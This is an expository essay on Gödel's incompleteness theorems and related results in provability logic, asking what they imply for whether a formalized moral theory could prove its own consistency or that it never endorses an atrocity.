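# Self-Reference, Provability and Self-Trust: What Gödel's and Löb's Theorems Mean for Proving Universal Claims about Values

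## Before 1931: formal proof, and Hilbert's demand for a proof of consistency

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, published in 1931, and Martin Löb's theorem, proved in 1955, are results in mathematical logic. They concern what a system of axioms can prove about its own proofs. Philosophers have since applied them outside mathematics, including to ethics. Suppose someone wrote a moral theory as a list of axioms, with rules for drawing conclusions from them. Could the theory prove that it will never endorse an atrocity, or that all its verdicts are right?

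Both would be claims about everything the theory can prove. A proof is a finite string of signs, and arithmetic can describe such strings because we can number them. Limits on what arithmetic can prove about proofs therefore apply to any theory that contains enough arithmetic, whatever else the theory is about. So the answers to the two moral questions depend on results about the natural numbers.

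### Peano Arithmetic as the example

A formal system, or theory, consists of a language, axioms and rules of inference, chosen so that a computer can check whether a given text is a proof. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the natural numbers. It is "first-order", meaning that its variables range over numbers but not over sets of numbers. Its language has a sign for zero, a stroke for "the next number after", signs for plus, times and equals, variables, and logical signs for "not", "and", "or", "if … then", "for all" and "there is". The numbers 1 and 2 have the names 0′ and 0″, which logicians call numerals.

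The first axioms are that zero comes after no number and that different numbers have different successors. Two more define addition, which Zach (2026), in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*, writes as t + 0 = t and t + s′ = (t + s)′. Another two define multiplication. The rest are axioms of induction: if F holds of 0, and F holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then F holds of every number. There is one such axiom for each formula F, so PA has infinitely many. This is not a problem because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out, checking whether a sentence has this form is routine and mechanical.

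Cheng (2020), in *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, defines a proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A formula at the end of a proof is a theorem. Here is a proof in PA that 1 + 1 = 2:

1. 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′ (second addition axiom)
2. 0′ + 0 = 0′ (first addition axiom)
3. 0′ + 0′ = 0″ (put 0′ for its equal, 0′ + 0, in line 1)

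A fully formal proof would need some extra lines to make the replacement in line 3, using an axiom about equality and the rule modus ponens (from A and "if A then B", infer B). Checking these lines takes only pattern matching.

Finding out whether a sentence has a proof is much harder. A computer can check every possible text in order of length, and if the sentence is a theorem, it will eventually reach a proof. If the sentence is not a theorem, the search never ends, and Alonzo Church showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide every case. Someone with an axiomatized moral theory would face this problem when trying to find out whether the theory implies that some atrocity is permissible. The computer could search for a century without finding such a proof, and they still would not know whether one exists.

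### A sentence, its truth, its name, and the claim that it is provable

The sentence "1 + 1 = 2" is a string of five signs. It is true because one and one make two, and it would be true even if nobody had devised PA. The quotation marks form a name for the string, which we need in order to talk about the string rather than about numbers. Philosophers call this mentioning an expression, as opposed to using it. Logicians write ⌜φ⌝ for the name of a formula φ. In arithmetic, that name is a numeral, determined by a code that Gödel introduced.

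The claim that "1 + 1 = 2" is provable in PA is a separate sentence about strings and rules. It contains the name of "1 + 1 = 2" but not the sentence itself. In his course text *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Wolfgang Schwarz abbreviates "A is provable" to a box in front of A, but warns that this notation is misleading because the longer sentence contains only the numeral for A.

A theory with too few axioms leaves some truths unproved, and a theory with a false axiom proves falsehoods. Because provability and truth can differ in these ways, "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ" is a substantive claim. Its first half mentions the sentence φ, and its second half uses it. A moral example is "if my theory proves 'lying is wrong', then lying is wrong". Someone who asserts this for every φ is claiming that everything the theory proves is true.

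### Consistency, soundness, and why one contradiction proves everything

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if all its theorems are true. Every sound theory is consistent, since 0 = 1 is false, but a consistent theory need not be sound. Solovay (2004), in *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, gives the example of PA with the added axiom "PA is not consistent". If PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, yet it proves something false. Ethics has simpler examples, since even a thoroughly monstrous moral theory can be consistent. A theory whose only axiom is "every promise may be broken" contradicts nothing, but few people would call it right.

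An inconsistent theory is worse, though, because it proves every sentence in its language. Hilbert (1927), in *The Foundations of Mathematics*, lists logical axioms from which this follows quickly. Suppose a theory proves "A and not-A", and let B be any sentence.

1. What the theory has proved holds under any further assumption, so: if not-B, then A and not-A.
2. An assumption that implies a contradiction is false, so: not-not-B.
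3. A double negation cancels, so: B.

Logicians call this explosion. A and B can be unrelated. If a moral theory contradicts itself about whether a promise to return a book is binding, it also proves both that torture is permissible and that it is forbidden. Some logicians have built "paraconsistent" logics that block the derivation, but PA uses classical logic, which allows it.

*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives three definitions of consistency that are equivalent because of explosion: the theory never proves both a sentence and its negation, it never proves one fixed absurdity, and there is at least one sentence it does not prove. By the third definition, showing that a theory never proves "this massacre is permissible" also shows that the theory is consistent. If the theory already proves that no massacre is permissible, then consistency alone ensures that it never proves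 that any particular massacre is permissible.

### A universal sentence and its instances

Hilbert's example was the equation 1 + a = a + 1. Anyone can verify an instance such as 1 + 3 = 3 + 1 by counting, but the universal sentence covers every number, and as Hilbert remarked, one cannot try out all numbers.

PA proves by induction that a + 1 = 1 + a for every number a. The addition axioms turn a + 1 into a′, so it remains to show that 1 + a = a′. This holds when a is 0, because 1 + 0 = 1 = 0′. If it holds for a, then 1 + a′ = (1 + a)′ = a″, so it also holds for the next number. By induction it holds for every number, so a proof of a few lines covers infinitely many cases.

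Without induction, a theory may prove every instance of a universal sentence but not the sentence itself. Robinson arithmetic, a much weaker theory than PA, keeps PA's axioms for successor, addition and multiplication but replaces induction with the axiom that every number except 0 is the successor of some number. It proves (2 + 3) + 4 = 2 + (3 + 4) and every other numerical case by calculation, but Cheng notes that it cannot prove the general law, (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) for all x, y and z. This is because its axioms also hold in structures that contain objects besides the ordinary numbers. The law fails in some of these structures, and calculations with ordinary numbers cannot rule them out.

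### What Hilbert asked for

David Hilbert (1862–1943), the leading German mathematician of his day, raised the problem of consistency in Paris in August 1900, in his list of open problems. For geometry, he could interpret points and lines using real numbers, so that a contradiction in geometry would yield one in the theory of the real numbers. But that theory needed a consistency proof too, and there was no obvious, more basic theory to reduce it to.

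Russell's paradox made consistency a pressing problem. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself exactly if it is not, so the set theory that mathematicians had been using informally was inconsistent. New axioms avoided the known paradoxes, but Hilbert also demanded a proof that contradictions were "absolutely impossible" (quoted by Thomas Glasman in IMA's *Historical Notes*, 2026). Meanwhile, the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, and for a time Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl, rejected much of the ordinary reasoning about infinite collections.

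From 1921 on, Hilbert answered with what historians call Hilbert's program. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* describes it, mathematicians were to put all of mathematics into formal systems and then prove, by "finitary" means, that no derivation in them ends in a contradiction. Finitary reasoning deals with signs that one can survey completely, such as rows of strokes. For example, 11 followed by 111 gives the same row as 111 followed by 11. Finitary reasoning permits calculation, but it permits general statements only as rules that apply to whatever numeral someone supplies. Hilbert never specified exactly which methods count as finitary. William Tait later argued that finitary reasoning coincides with primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory weaker than PA.

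Formal proofs suit this kind of reasoning because they are finite sequences of signs. By explosion, to prove consistency it is enough to show that no proof ends in 0 ≠ 0 (textbooks now tend to use 0 = 1). Hilbert compared this task to proving that the square root of 2 is irrational, where one shows that no two numerals a and b satisfy a² = 2b².

Consistency is thus a universal claim: no sequence of formulas is a derivation of 0 = 1. For a theory T, the sentence Con(T) expresses this as "for every x, x does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in T". A computer can check each instance, since it concerns only one sequence of formulas. But a billion successful checks do not prove Con(T), just as checking a billion values of a does not prove that 1 + a = a + 1 for every a.

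Weyl objected that such a proof would establish consistency, not truth. Hilbert had a partial reply. The full system, infinite methods included, might prove Fermat's claim that aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ has no solution in positive whole numbers when p is greater than 2. If there were a solution, it could be confirmed by a calculation, which could be written out as a proof in the system. The system would then prove both the equation and its denial. So if the system is consistent and proves Fermat's claim, the claim is true.

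The reply works for universal claims whose counterexamples the system can establish by calculation. It does not work for existence claims, such as the false theorem in Solovay's example that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. It does not obviously help with ethics either. Unless a moral theory's axioms already settle each particular act correctly, the theory can contain a wrong general principle and still be consistent.

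### How the proof was supposed to run

In Zach's reconstruction, Hilbert's method begins with the part of arithmetic that has no "for all" or "there is". Every formula in this part can be calculated to be true or false. The axioms are true, and modus ponens derives only truths from truths, so no derivation can reach the false formula 0 ≠ 0.

To bring in the rest, Hilbert replaced "for all" and "there is" with terms of the form εₓA(x), which stand for the least number with property A if there is one. The governing axiom is that if A holds of anything, it holds of εₓA(x). Suppose a derivation of 0 ≠ 0 contains just one such term, and we replace it with 0 throughout. If the axioms about the term all come out true, the derivation goes from truths to a falsehood, which is impossible. If one comes out false, it must have the form "if A(k) then A(0)", with A(k) true. We then test 1, 2, 3 and so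 on up to k, and replace the term with the first number that has property A instead of 0. The axioms are now all true, so the derivation is again impossible.

Real derivations contain many such terms, some inside others, and Hilbert's school needed a proof that this substitution procedure always ends. In 1928 Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians in Bologna that his colleagues had proved this for number theory and that analysis lacked only an elementary finiteness theorem. He was too optimistic, because John von Neumann soon found a counterexample to the procedure that Hilbert's student Wilhelm Ackermann had proposed. Zach observes that the proof of termination may also need reasoning that is not finitary.

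### Why a theory's own word would count for little

Hilbert had good reason to insist on elementary means. If a theory T is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, including Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. The probability that T proves Con(T) is therefore 1 if T is inconsistent, and it cannot be higher if T is consistent. So learning only that T proves Con(T) can never raise the odds that T is consistent. The same holds for a moral theory that proves all its own verdicts right. The theory that gave the wrong verdict about the borrowed book also proves that all its verdicts are right.

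A proof can persuade a doubter only if it doesn't assume what they doubt. Henri Poincaré complained in 1906 that Hilbert could not meet this condition, because a proof that induction is consistent would itself have to use induction. Hilbert answered by distinguishing two kinds of induction. The first is the insight that we build up any row of signs step by step and can take it apart again. The second is PA's formal axiom, which applies to every formula of the language, however many times "for all" appears in it. He thought the first, weaker kind could be used to prove the second consistent. That would require a part of mathematics to prove the consistency of the whole, which is impossible because, as Gödel showed, even the whole cannot prove it.

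## 1931: how a formula about numbers comes to speak of itself

Formulas of PA can refer to a string of signs only through Gödel's code, which gives every string a number. Claims about strings then correspond to claims about numbers, and PA can prove many of these by calculation.

### Numbering formulas and proofs

Let the sign 0 have the code 1, the stroke ′ the code 2, the sign = the code 3, and the variable x the code 4. The Gödel number of a formula is the product of the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, one for each sign in order, with each prime raised to the code of its sign. The signs of 0 = 0 have the codes 1, 3 and 1, so its Gödel number is 2¹ · 3³ · 5¹ = 2 · 27 · 5 = 270. The name ⌜0 = 0⌝ is the numeral for 270, a zero followed by 270 strokes.

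Decoding works because every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. For example, 18 = 2¹ · 3², and the exponents 1 and 2 are the codes for 0 and ′, so 18 is the number of 0′. The number 10 = 2 · 5 codes nothing, because it has 5 as a factor but not 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* uses the same method, Gödel's own, but gives = the code 5, so 0 = 0 gets the number 2,430. Any coding works if a computer can translate in both directions.

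Properties of formulas now correspond to properties of numbers. For example, a formula begins with the sign 0 exactly when its number is divisible by 2 but not by 4, and PA can express this with its signs for multiplication and equality.

A proof is a sequence of formulas, so we can number it in the same way, using the numbers of its lines as exponents. If the first line is 0 = 0, the number of the proof is a multiple of 2²⁷⁰, which already has 82 digits. Nobody needs to write such numbers out, because Gödel's argument requires only that they exist and that calculations with them would end.

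A computer can always determine whether x is the number of a proof of formula number y. It factors x, reads off the exponents, and checks that each is the number of an axiom or of a formula that follows from earlier lines by a rule, and that the last exponent is y. Checking the rules is also arithmetic, so for modus ponens the computer needs a function that calculates the number of "if A then B" from the numbers of A and B.

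For each formal system T, an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) expresses this relation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if T contains at least Robinson arithmetic, it proves Prf_T(n, m) when n is the number of a proof of formula number m, and proves ¬Prf_T(n, m), where ¬ means "not", when n is not.

Prov_T(y) abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf_T(x, y)". If φ has a proof, T can prove Prov_T(⌜φ⌝) by checking the number that codes that proof. If φ has no proof, T can prove for each number separately that it does not code a proof of φ, but this does not give T a proof that no number does.

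The same method works for a moral theory that contains arithmetic, once signs such as "promise" and "permissible" also have codes. The sentence "This massacre is permissible" then has some number m, and the arithmetical sentence ¬Prov_T(m) expresses the claim that the theory never proves it.

### The fixed-point lemma

Gödel used a formula that describes its own number through a calculation. With this code, a formula cannot contain the numeral for its own number, because the numeral for n is n + 1 signs long and any formula that contains it has a number much larger than n.

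The calculation is substitution. Let sub(n, m) be the number of the formula we get by replacing the variable x in formula number n with the numeral for m. For example, the formula x = 0 has the number 2⁴ · 3³ · 5¹ = 2,160. So sub(2160, 0) is the number of 0 = 0, which is 270, and sub(2160, 1) is the number of 0′ = 0, which is 15,750. We can also substitute a formula's own number into it. Formula number sub(2160, 2160) consists of a zero, 2,160 strokes, an equals sign and another zero, and it states (falsely) that 2,160 is 0.

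The fixed-point lemma, or diagonal lemma, concerns any formula ψ(x) with one free variable, meaning one that no "for all" or "there is" governs. For every such formula there is a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝), where ↔ means "if and only if". We can build G as follows:

1. Let D(x) be the formula ψ(sub(x, x)).
2. Let d be the number of D(x).
3. Let G be D(d), which we get by putting the numeral for d in place of x. Written out, G is ψ(sub(d, d)).
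4. Now work out sub(d, d). Formula number d is D(x), and putting the numeral for d in place of x gives D(d), which is G. So sub(d, d) is the number of G.
5. T can carry out this calculation, so it proves sub(d, d) = ⌜G⌝.
6. Equal numbers have the same properties, so T proves ψ(sub(d, d)) ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝). The left side is G.

PA has no symbol for sub, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses a formula S(x, y, z) that expresses "sub(x, y) is z". D(x) becomes "there is a y such that ψ(y) and S(x, x, y)". In step 5, T then has to prove that the number of G is the only number that satisfies S(d, d, y).

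Gödel proved only the case he needed, in which ψ(x) is "x is not provable". The general lemma apparently goes back to Rudolf Carnap in 1934. It applies to any predicate of sentences that the theory can express, including a predicate for what somebody knows, if the theory has one.

Gödel denied that the construction is circular in a footnote that Kripke (2020) quotes in *Gödel's Theorem and Direct Self-Reference*. He wrote that the sentence at first only asserts that the result of a certain substitution is unprovable, and that this result then turns out to be the sentence itself. *Self-Reference and Relative Incompleteness* (2026) similarly notes that we write down the formula D(x) before we substitute its number, so we never use a sentence that we have not yet built.

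The philosopher W. V. Quine devised an English counterpart, which Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, gives as the main example of the liar paradox. Take the phrase "yields falsehood when appended to its own quotation" and append it to its own quotation. The resulting sentence describes a string, and that string is the sentence itself, although it contains no word such as "this". A version for provability would be:

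"has no proof when appended to its own quotation" has no proof when appended to its own quotation.

The phrase corresponds to D(x), the quotation corresponds to the numeral for d, and appending a phrase to its own quotation corresponds to computing sub(x, x).

### Whether G is really about itself

Gödel's sentence is literally a statement about numbers, like "270 is even". Popular accounts often paraphrase it as "I am unprovable", but only the code connects the sentence with one of those numbers. Under a different code, the same string might be about another formula, or about no formula.

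The lemma also establishes less than the gloss suggests. T proves that G and ψ(⌜G⌝) are both true or both false, but they can still differ in meaning. For example, ψ(x) could be "x is even". Under the code above, every formula has an even number, because the exponent of 2 is never zero. The number of 0 = 0 is 270, and PA proves that 0 = 0 if and only if 270 is even, because it proves both sides. So 0 = 0 is a fixed point of "x is even", but nobody would call it a statement about its own number.

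Halbach and Visser (2014), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic I*, asked what it could mean for an arithmetical sentence to ascribe a property to itself. Halbach (2021), in *Self-Reference in Arithmetic*, presents a criterion that he suspects the logicians Georg Kreisel and Leon Henkin tacitly shared in the 1950s. The sentence must have the form φ(t), where φ(x) expresses the property and t is a term whose value is the number of φ(t). By this standard 0 = 0 does not ascribe evenness to itself. If the language has a sign for sub, then G does ascribe ψ to itself, since G is ψ(sub(d, d)) and the value of sub(d, d) is the number of G. PA's own language has no such sign and must express sub using "there is a y", so there G contains no term whose value is the number of G.

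Even with this criterion, the facts about a self-referential sentence can depend on the code, the formula that expresses the property, and the method for constructing the sentence. For example, if the code begins with the prime 3 instead of 2, every formula gets an odd number, and PA disproves the sentence that ascribes evenness to itself. In *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*, Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) see little hope of a stable answer for evenness.

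Halbach illustrates the other two choices with a puzzle. Let (A) be the sentence "(A) = (A)", and let (B) be "(B) = (A)". If each ascribes to itself the property of being identical with (A), then (A) does so truly and (B) falsely. But (A) might equally be ascribing to itself the property of being identical with itself. Kreisel used this kind of ambiguity to answer Henkin's question about the sentence that asserts its own provability. In a version due to Henkin, the formula for provability is "x is provable and x ≠ t", where t names the sentence "t is provable and t ≠ t". The formula holds of exactly the provable sentences, since the one sentence it excludes is false and therefore not provable. By the criterion, the excluded sentence asserts its own provability, and T disproves it, but the usual construction applied to the same formula yields a sentence that T proves.

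Grabmayr and colleagues call the first kind of sentence accidental and propose conditions on the code and the method of construction that rule it out. A common requirement on codes is that a formula have a larger number than any of its parts. With ordinary numerals, this prevents a formula from containing the numeral for its own number. In *Self-reference Upfront*, Grabmayr and Visser (2020) construct codes that meet the requirement but still allow a formula to contain its own numeral, using shorter numerals modelled on binary notation. Halbach suggests that arithmetic may be unable to represent full self-reference.

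Gödel's theorem does not depend on the outcome, because its proof uses only the equivalence. For the standard provability formula, T also proves that all fixed points of "x is not provable" are equivalent. Direct self-reference is possible too. Kripke's example is the sentence "Jack is short", where "Jack" is a name we have given to that sentence itself. In arithmetic, he gives each formula A(x) of the original language a new constant a, with an axiom that a equals the Gödel number of A(a). The constants are only new names for particular numbers, so they don't let the theory prove anything new in the original language, and Gödel's argument still works.

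### The first incompleteness theorem

Let T be any formal system that contains Robinson arithmetic, and let ψ(x) be "x is not provable in T". The lemma gives a sentence G such that T proves G ↔ ¬Prov_T(⌜G⌝).

Suppose T proves G. Then some number n codes the proof, and T proves this fact, Prf_T(n, ⌜G⌝), and therefore Prov_T(⌜G⌝). By the equivalence, T also proves ¬G. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G.

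Suppose instead that T proves ¬G. By the equivalence, it proves that some number codes a proof of G. But if T is consistent, it does not prove G as well, so no number codes such a proof, and T can prove this for 0, 1, 2 and so on. This isn't a contradiction, since no single proof can use infinitely many theorems. Gödel therefore made the stronger assumption that T is ω-consistent (omega-consistent), meaning that it never proves "some number has F" while disproving F of each number in turn. Under this assumption, T does not prove ¬G.

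It is enough to assume this for properties F that a computer can check, an assumption logicians call 1-consistency. Some assumption beyond consistency is necessary. Take again PA with the added axiom "PA is not consistent". This theory is consistent if PA is, but it disproves its own Gödel sentence. It proves that PA contains a contradiction and hence, by explosion, that every sentence has a proof, including G. By the equivalence, ¬G follows. *On the Depth of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem* (Cheng, 2020) gives the weakest assumption under which T can neither prove nor disprove G, which is that T remains consistent when Con(T) is added.

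If T is consistent, G is true, since G has no proof in T and is equivalent to the claim that it has none. G is unprovable only relative to T, because a theory that adds G to T as an axiom proves it in one line. That theory has its own Gödel sentence, as does each theory made by adding further Gödel sentences. Adding ¬G to T instead also produces no contradiction, but the resulting theory is true only in structures with objects beyond the ordinary numbers, one of which serves as a code for a proof of G.

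Gödel's theorem alone does not show that every moral theory leaves some moral question open, because the undecided sentence constructed in his proof is about numbers. For example, if we add the axiom "every act is permissible" to PA, the resulting theory is incomplete, but it still implies that each particular act is permissible.

Gödel's theorem does not apply to some theories. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that the arithmetic of addition alone is complete, meaning that it proves or disproves every sentence in its language. Alfred Tarski later showed the same for the elementary arithmetic of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication. An ethical theory that only added and compared amounts of welfare could use Tarski's arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem would give no reason to expect sums or comparisons it couldn't settle. But Tarski's arithmetic has no way to number proofs,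 so the ethical theory could not use it to state that all its own verdicts are right.

### Rosser's improvement

In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser replaced G with a sentence that T can neither prove nor refute as long as T is consistent. He used a modified provability formula: "some number y codes a proof of x, and no number smaller than y codes a proof of the negation of x". If T is consistent, this formula is true of the same sentences as Prov_T. Applying the lemma to the formula's negation gives a sentence R that T proves equivalent to "for every proof of R, there is a proof of ¬R with a smaller number".

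Suppose T is consistent and proves R, and let n be the number of the proof. Then ¬R has no proof. T therefore proves that n codes a proof of R and that none of the finitely many numbers below n codes a proof of ¬R. This contradicts the statement equivalent to R, so T also proves ¬R, which is impossible because T is consistent.

Now suppose T is consistent and proves ¬R, with a proof whose number is m. Then R has no proof, and T proves, for each number up to m, that it does not code a proof of R. So T proves that any proof of R would have a number larger than m, and that m codes a proof of ¬R. By the equivalence, T then proves R, which is again impossible.

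In the second half of Gödel's proof, T had to rule out infinitely many numbers, one by one, as proofs of G. Here each search for a proof stops at n or m. Since the theorem now requires only consistency, it covers monstrous moral theories as well as correct ones, and people who disagree about which theories are correct can still agree that it applies.

### Truth, and the liar

Arithmetic can define provability in T but, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot define truth. Suppose T had a formula Tr(x) such that, for every sentence A in its language, T proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A. By the lemma, there would be a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). But T would also prove Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, and therefore L ↔ ¬L. So if T is consistent, it has no such formula. By similar reasoning, no formula of arithmetic is true of exactly the Gödel numbers of the true arithmetical sentences.

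The liar sentence L, "this sentence is not true", is true if and only if it is not true. G avoids this contradiction by using "provable" in place of "true". If T proves G, then T is inconsistent. If T does not prove G, then G is true, and no contradiction follows, because a sentence can be true without having a proof.

Yanofsky derives both results from one scheme, which we can picture as a table. Each row is for a formula with one free variable, A₁(x), A₂(x) and so on, and column n records whether that formula is true of n. If we reverse every entry on the diagonal, the result differs from each row in at least one place, so no formula in the list expresses "Aₙ is not true of n". Arithmetic therefore cannot define truth, because if it could, some formula would express this. But the list does include a formula for "T does not prove Aₙ of n", and applying this formula to its own number in the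 list gives a Gödel sentence.

In 1930 Gödel was trying to advance Hilbert's program by using arithmetic to prove the consistency of analysis. He needed a notion of truth, ran into the liar paradox, and concluded that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. A weaker form of incompleteness follows. An arithmetical formula can define the provable sentences but not the true ones, so the two sets differ, and if all the provable sentences are true, then some true sentence has no proof. This argument does not produce an example of such a sentence. It also relies on the notion of truth, which some philosophers in the Vienna Circle regarded as suspect or meaningless. Gödel was close to the Circle, so he then worked out the version that assumes ω-consistency instead.

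Salehi (2017), in *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Gödel's Second Incompleteness*, proves a single theorem that covers both cases. It implies that a sound theory that includes PA fails to prove some arithmetical truth if a formula of arithmetic defines its axioms, even if no computer can recognize them.

A moral theory cannot express its own soundness in the single sentence "everything this theory proves is true", because by Tarski's theorem it cannot define truth for its own language. It has to use the scheme "if ⌜φ⌝ is provable, then φ", with a separate sentence for each φ. But arithmetic can define truth for arithmetical sentences up to any fixed complexity, measured by how often "for all" and "there is" alternate. So a single sentence can state that all the theory's arithmetical theorems up to a given complexity are true.

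The lemma also limits some moral rules. Suppose a moral theory has a predicate for "it is wrong to assert sentence number x" and implies, for every sentence in its language, that asserting the sentence is wrong if and only if the sentence is false. "Not wrong to assert" then behaves exactly as Tr(x) does, and the theory is inconsistent. A theory can consistently include the weaker rule that asserting a falsehood is always wrong. But by the lemma, there is a sentence S that such a theory proves equivalent to "it is wrong to assert S". If S were false, asserting it would be wrong, and S would then be true. So the theory proves S, and it also proves that asserting S is wrong.

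## 1931 to 1955: why a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, or that any sentence is unprovable

The proof that a consistent theory T does not prove its Gödel sentence G concerns only numbers and finite strings, so if T contains PA, the proof can be carried out in T. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then G has no proof in T". T also proves that G is equivalent to "G has no proof in T", so it proves "if T is consistent, then G". If T proved its own consistency, it would then prove G, so a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.

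If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T). This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. According to Cheng, Gödel announced the result in October 1930 and sketched a proof in his 1931 paper, promising the details in a sequel he never published. Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave the first detailed proof in a 1939 textbook.

### The derivability conditions

Most of the work lies in showing that T really can carry out the argument. Hilbert and Bernays reduced this task to a few properties of Prov_T, and Löb later simplified their list. Below, → means "if … then", and □φ abbreviates Prov_T(⌜φ⌝). The conditions apply to all sentences φ and ψ:

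- D1: If T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can check the number that codes a proof of φ. D2 expresses modus ponens. Given proofs of φ → ψ and φ, we can join them and add ψ as the last line, so to establish D2, T only has to prove that any two strings can be joined. D3 is D1 turned into a theorem of T, which states that if φ has a proof, then T proves that φ has one.

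D3 takes the most work to prove. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that the proof for PA would take about a dozen pages, and omits it. Salehi observes that all existing proofs establish a more general result, that T proves σ → □σ whenever σ states that some number has a certain property that a computer can check. D3 is the special case where σ is □φ, which states that some number codes a proof of φ. Robinson arithmetic is strong enough for the first incompleteness theorem but too weak for this argument, so from here on T contains PA.

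Predicates other than provability also meet these conditions. Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that the formula x = x does, because T proves ⌜φ⌝ = ⌜φ⌝ for every φ. The proofs below hold for any predicate that meets D1 to D3, whatever it means. For x = x, they yield only the trivial result that a consistent T does not prove that the Gödel number of "0 = 1" differs from itself.

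### The proof of the second theorem

Let G be the Gödel sentence, so that T proves G ↔ ¬□G. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). T proves each of these lines:

1. G → ¬□G (fixed-point lemma)
2. □(G → ¬□G) (D1)
3. □G → □¬□G (D2)
4. □G → □□G (D3)
5. □G → □(0 = 1) (lines 3 and 4)
6. Con(T) → ¬□G (line 5, reversed)
7. Con(T) → G (line 6 and the fixed-point lemma)

Line 5 holds because a proof of G would yield proofs of both □G and ¬□G. T can prove, using D1 and D2, that two such proofs combine into a proof of 0 = 1.

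Now suppose that T proves Con(T). By line 7 it proves G, and by the first incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

### Why T never proves that a sentence is unprovable

Con(T) states that one particular sentence, 0 = 1, has no proof. We might hope that T could prove this of some other sentence. But let φ be any sentence at all. T proves:

1. 0 = 1 → φ (explosion, since T refutes 0 = 1)
2. □(0 = 1 → φ) (D1)
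3. □(0 = 1) → □φ (D2)
4. ¬□φ → Con(T) (line 3, reversed)

Line 4 states that if even one sentence has no proof, then T is consistent. So if T proved ¬□φ, it would also prove Con(T), and by the second theorem it would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore never proves that a given sentence is unprovable in it. *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable* (Boolos, 1994) states that if mathematics is consistent, "no claim of the form 'claim X can't be proved' can be proved."

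This holds for every sentence, including those that T refutes. For example, PA proves that 2 + 2 is not 5. If PA is consistent, it does not prove 2 + 2 = 5, but it also does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable. A refutation of φ rules out a proof of φ only in a consistent theory, because an inconsistent one proves both. Whenever T refutes φ, it does prove the conditional Con(T) → ¬□φ. Together with line 4, this means that T proves "φ is unprovable" and "T is consistent" equivalent for every sentence φ that it refutes.

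We can now answer one of the moral questions from the beginning, whether a moral theory could prove that it will never endorse an atrocity. Suppose a consistent moral theory contains PA and has the axiom "no massacre is permissible". For each particular massacre, the theory proves that the massacre is not permissible. It also proves that if the theory is consistent, it does not prove "this massacre is permissible". But it does not prove, without assuming its own consistency, that it never proves this sentence. It therefore does not prove the general claim that it never proves any massacre permissible, since the general claim implies the particular one.

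So the theory proves a universal claim about massacres but not the corresponding universal claim about its own proofs. This obstacle does not depend on the theory's moral content, since a consistent theory with the axiom "every massacre is permissible" also cannot prove that it never proves a massacre wrong.

### Every instance, but not the universal sentence

If PA is consistent, then for each number, it can prove by calculation that the number does not code a proof of 0 = 1. PA can also prove every bounded version, such as "no number below a googol codes a proof of 0 = 1", because each covers only finitely many cases. Similarly, a consistent moral theory can prove that none of its proofs with fewer than a billion symbols shows that a given massacre is permissible.

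Such proofs can be far too long to write down. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) discusses a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has no proof with a code below N", where N is an enormous number defined by a short formula. If the sentence had such a proof, T could also refute the sentence by verifying that proof, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the sentence is therefore true, and T can prove it by checking every code below N, but every proof of it has a code of at least N.

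In a consistent PA, induction does not lead from the instances to the universal sentence. PA proves the base case, that 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1. If it also proved the induction step, that for all x, if x does not code such a proof then neither does x + 1, Con(PA) would follow. By the second theorem, a consistent PA does not prove this step, although it proves the step for each particular number.

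### Non-standard numbers

If PA is consistent, so is PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). If the enlarged theory contained a contradiction, PA would prove that ¬Con(PA) leads to a contradiction, and so would prove Con(PA). PA can do that only if it is inconsistent. Yet the enlarged theory proves that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, and it also proves that 0 does not code such a proof, that 1 does not, that 2 does not, and so on for each particular number.

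We can make sense of this with Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved in 1929. It states that every consistent first-order theory is true in some structure. So there is a structure in which all the axioms of PA hold and some object c satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". Since c is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on, the structure must contain more than the ordinary numbers. Logicians call the additional objects non-standard numbers.

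PA proves that the only numbers below 3 are 0, 1 and 2, and it proves a similar sentence for every other numeral, so c is larger than every ordinary number. PA also proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so the structure contains c − 1, c − 2, c − 3 and so on, none of which is an ordinary number. The structure also contains c + 1 and 2c.

A proof is a finite string of signs. The "proof" that c codes has infinitely many lines or a line with infinitely many signs, so it is not a real proof, and its presence in the structure is no evidence that PA is inconsistent.

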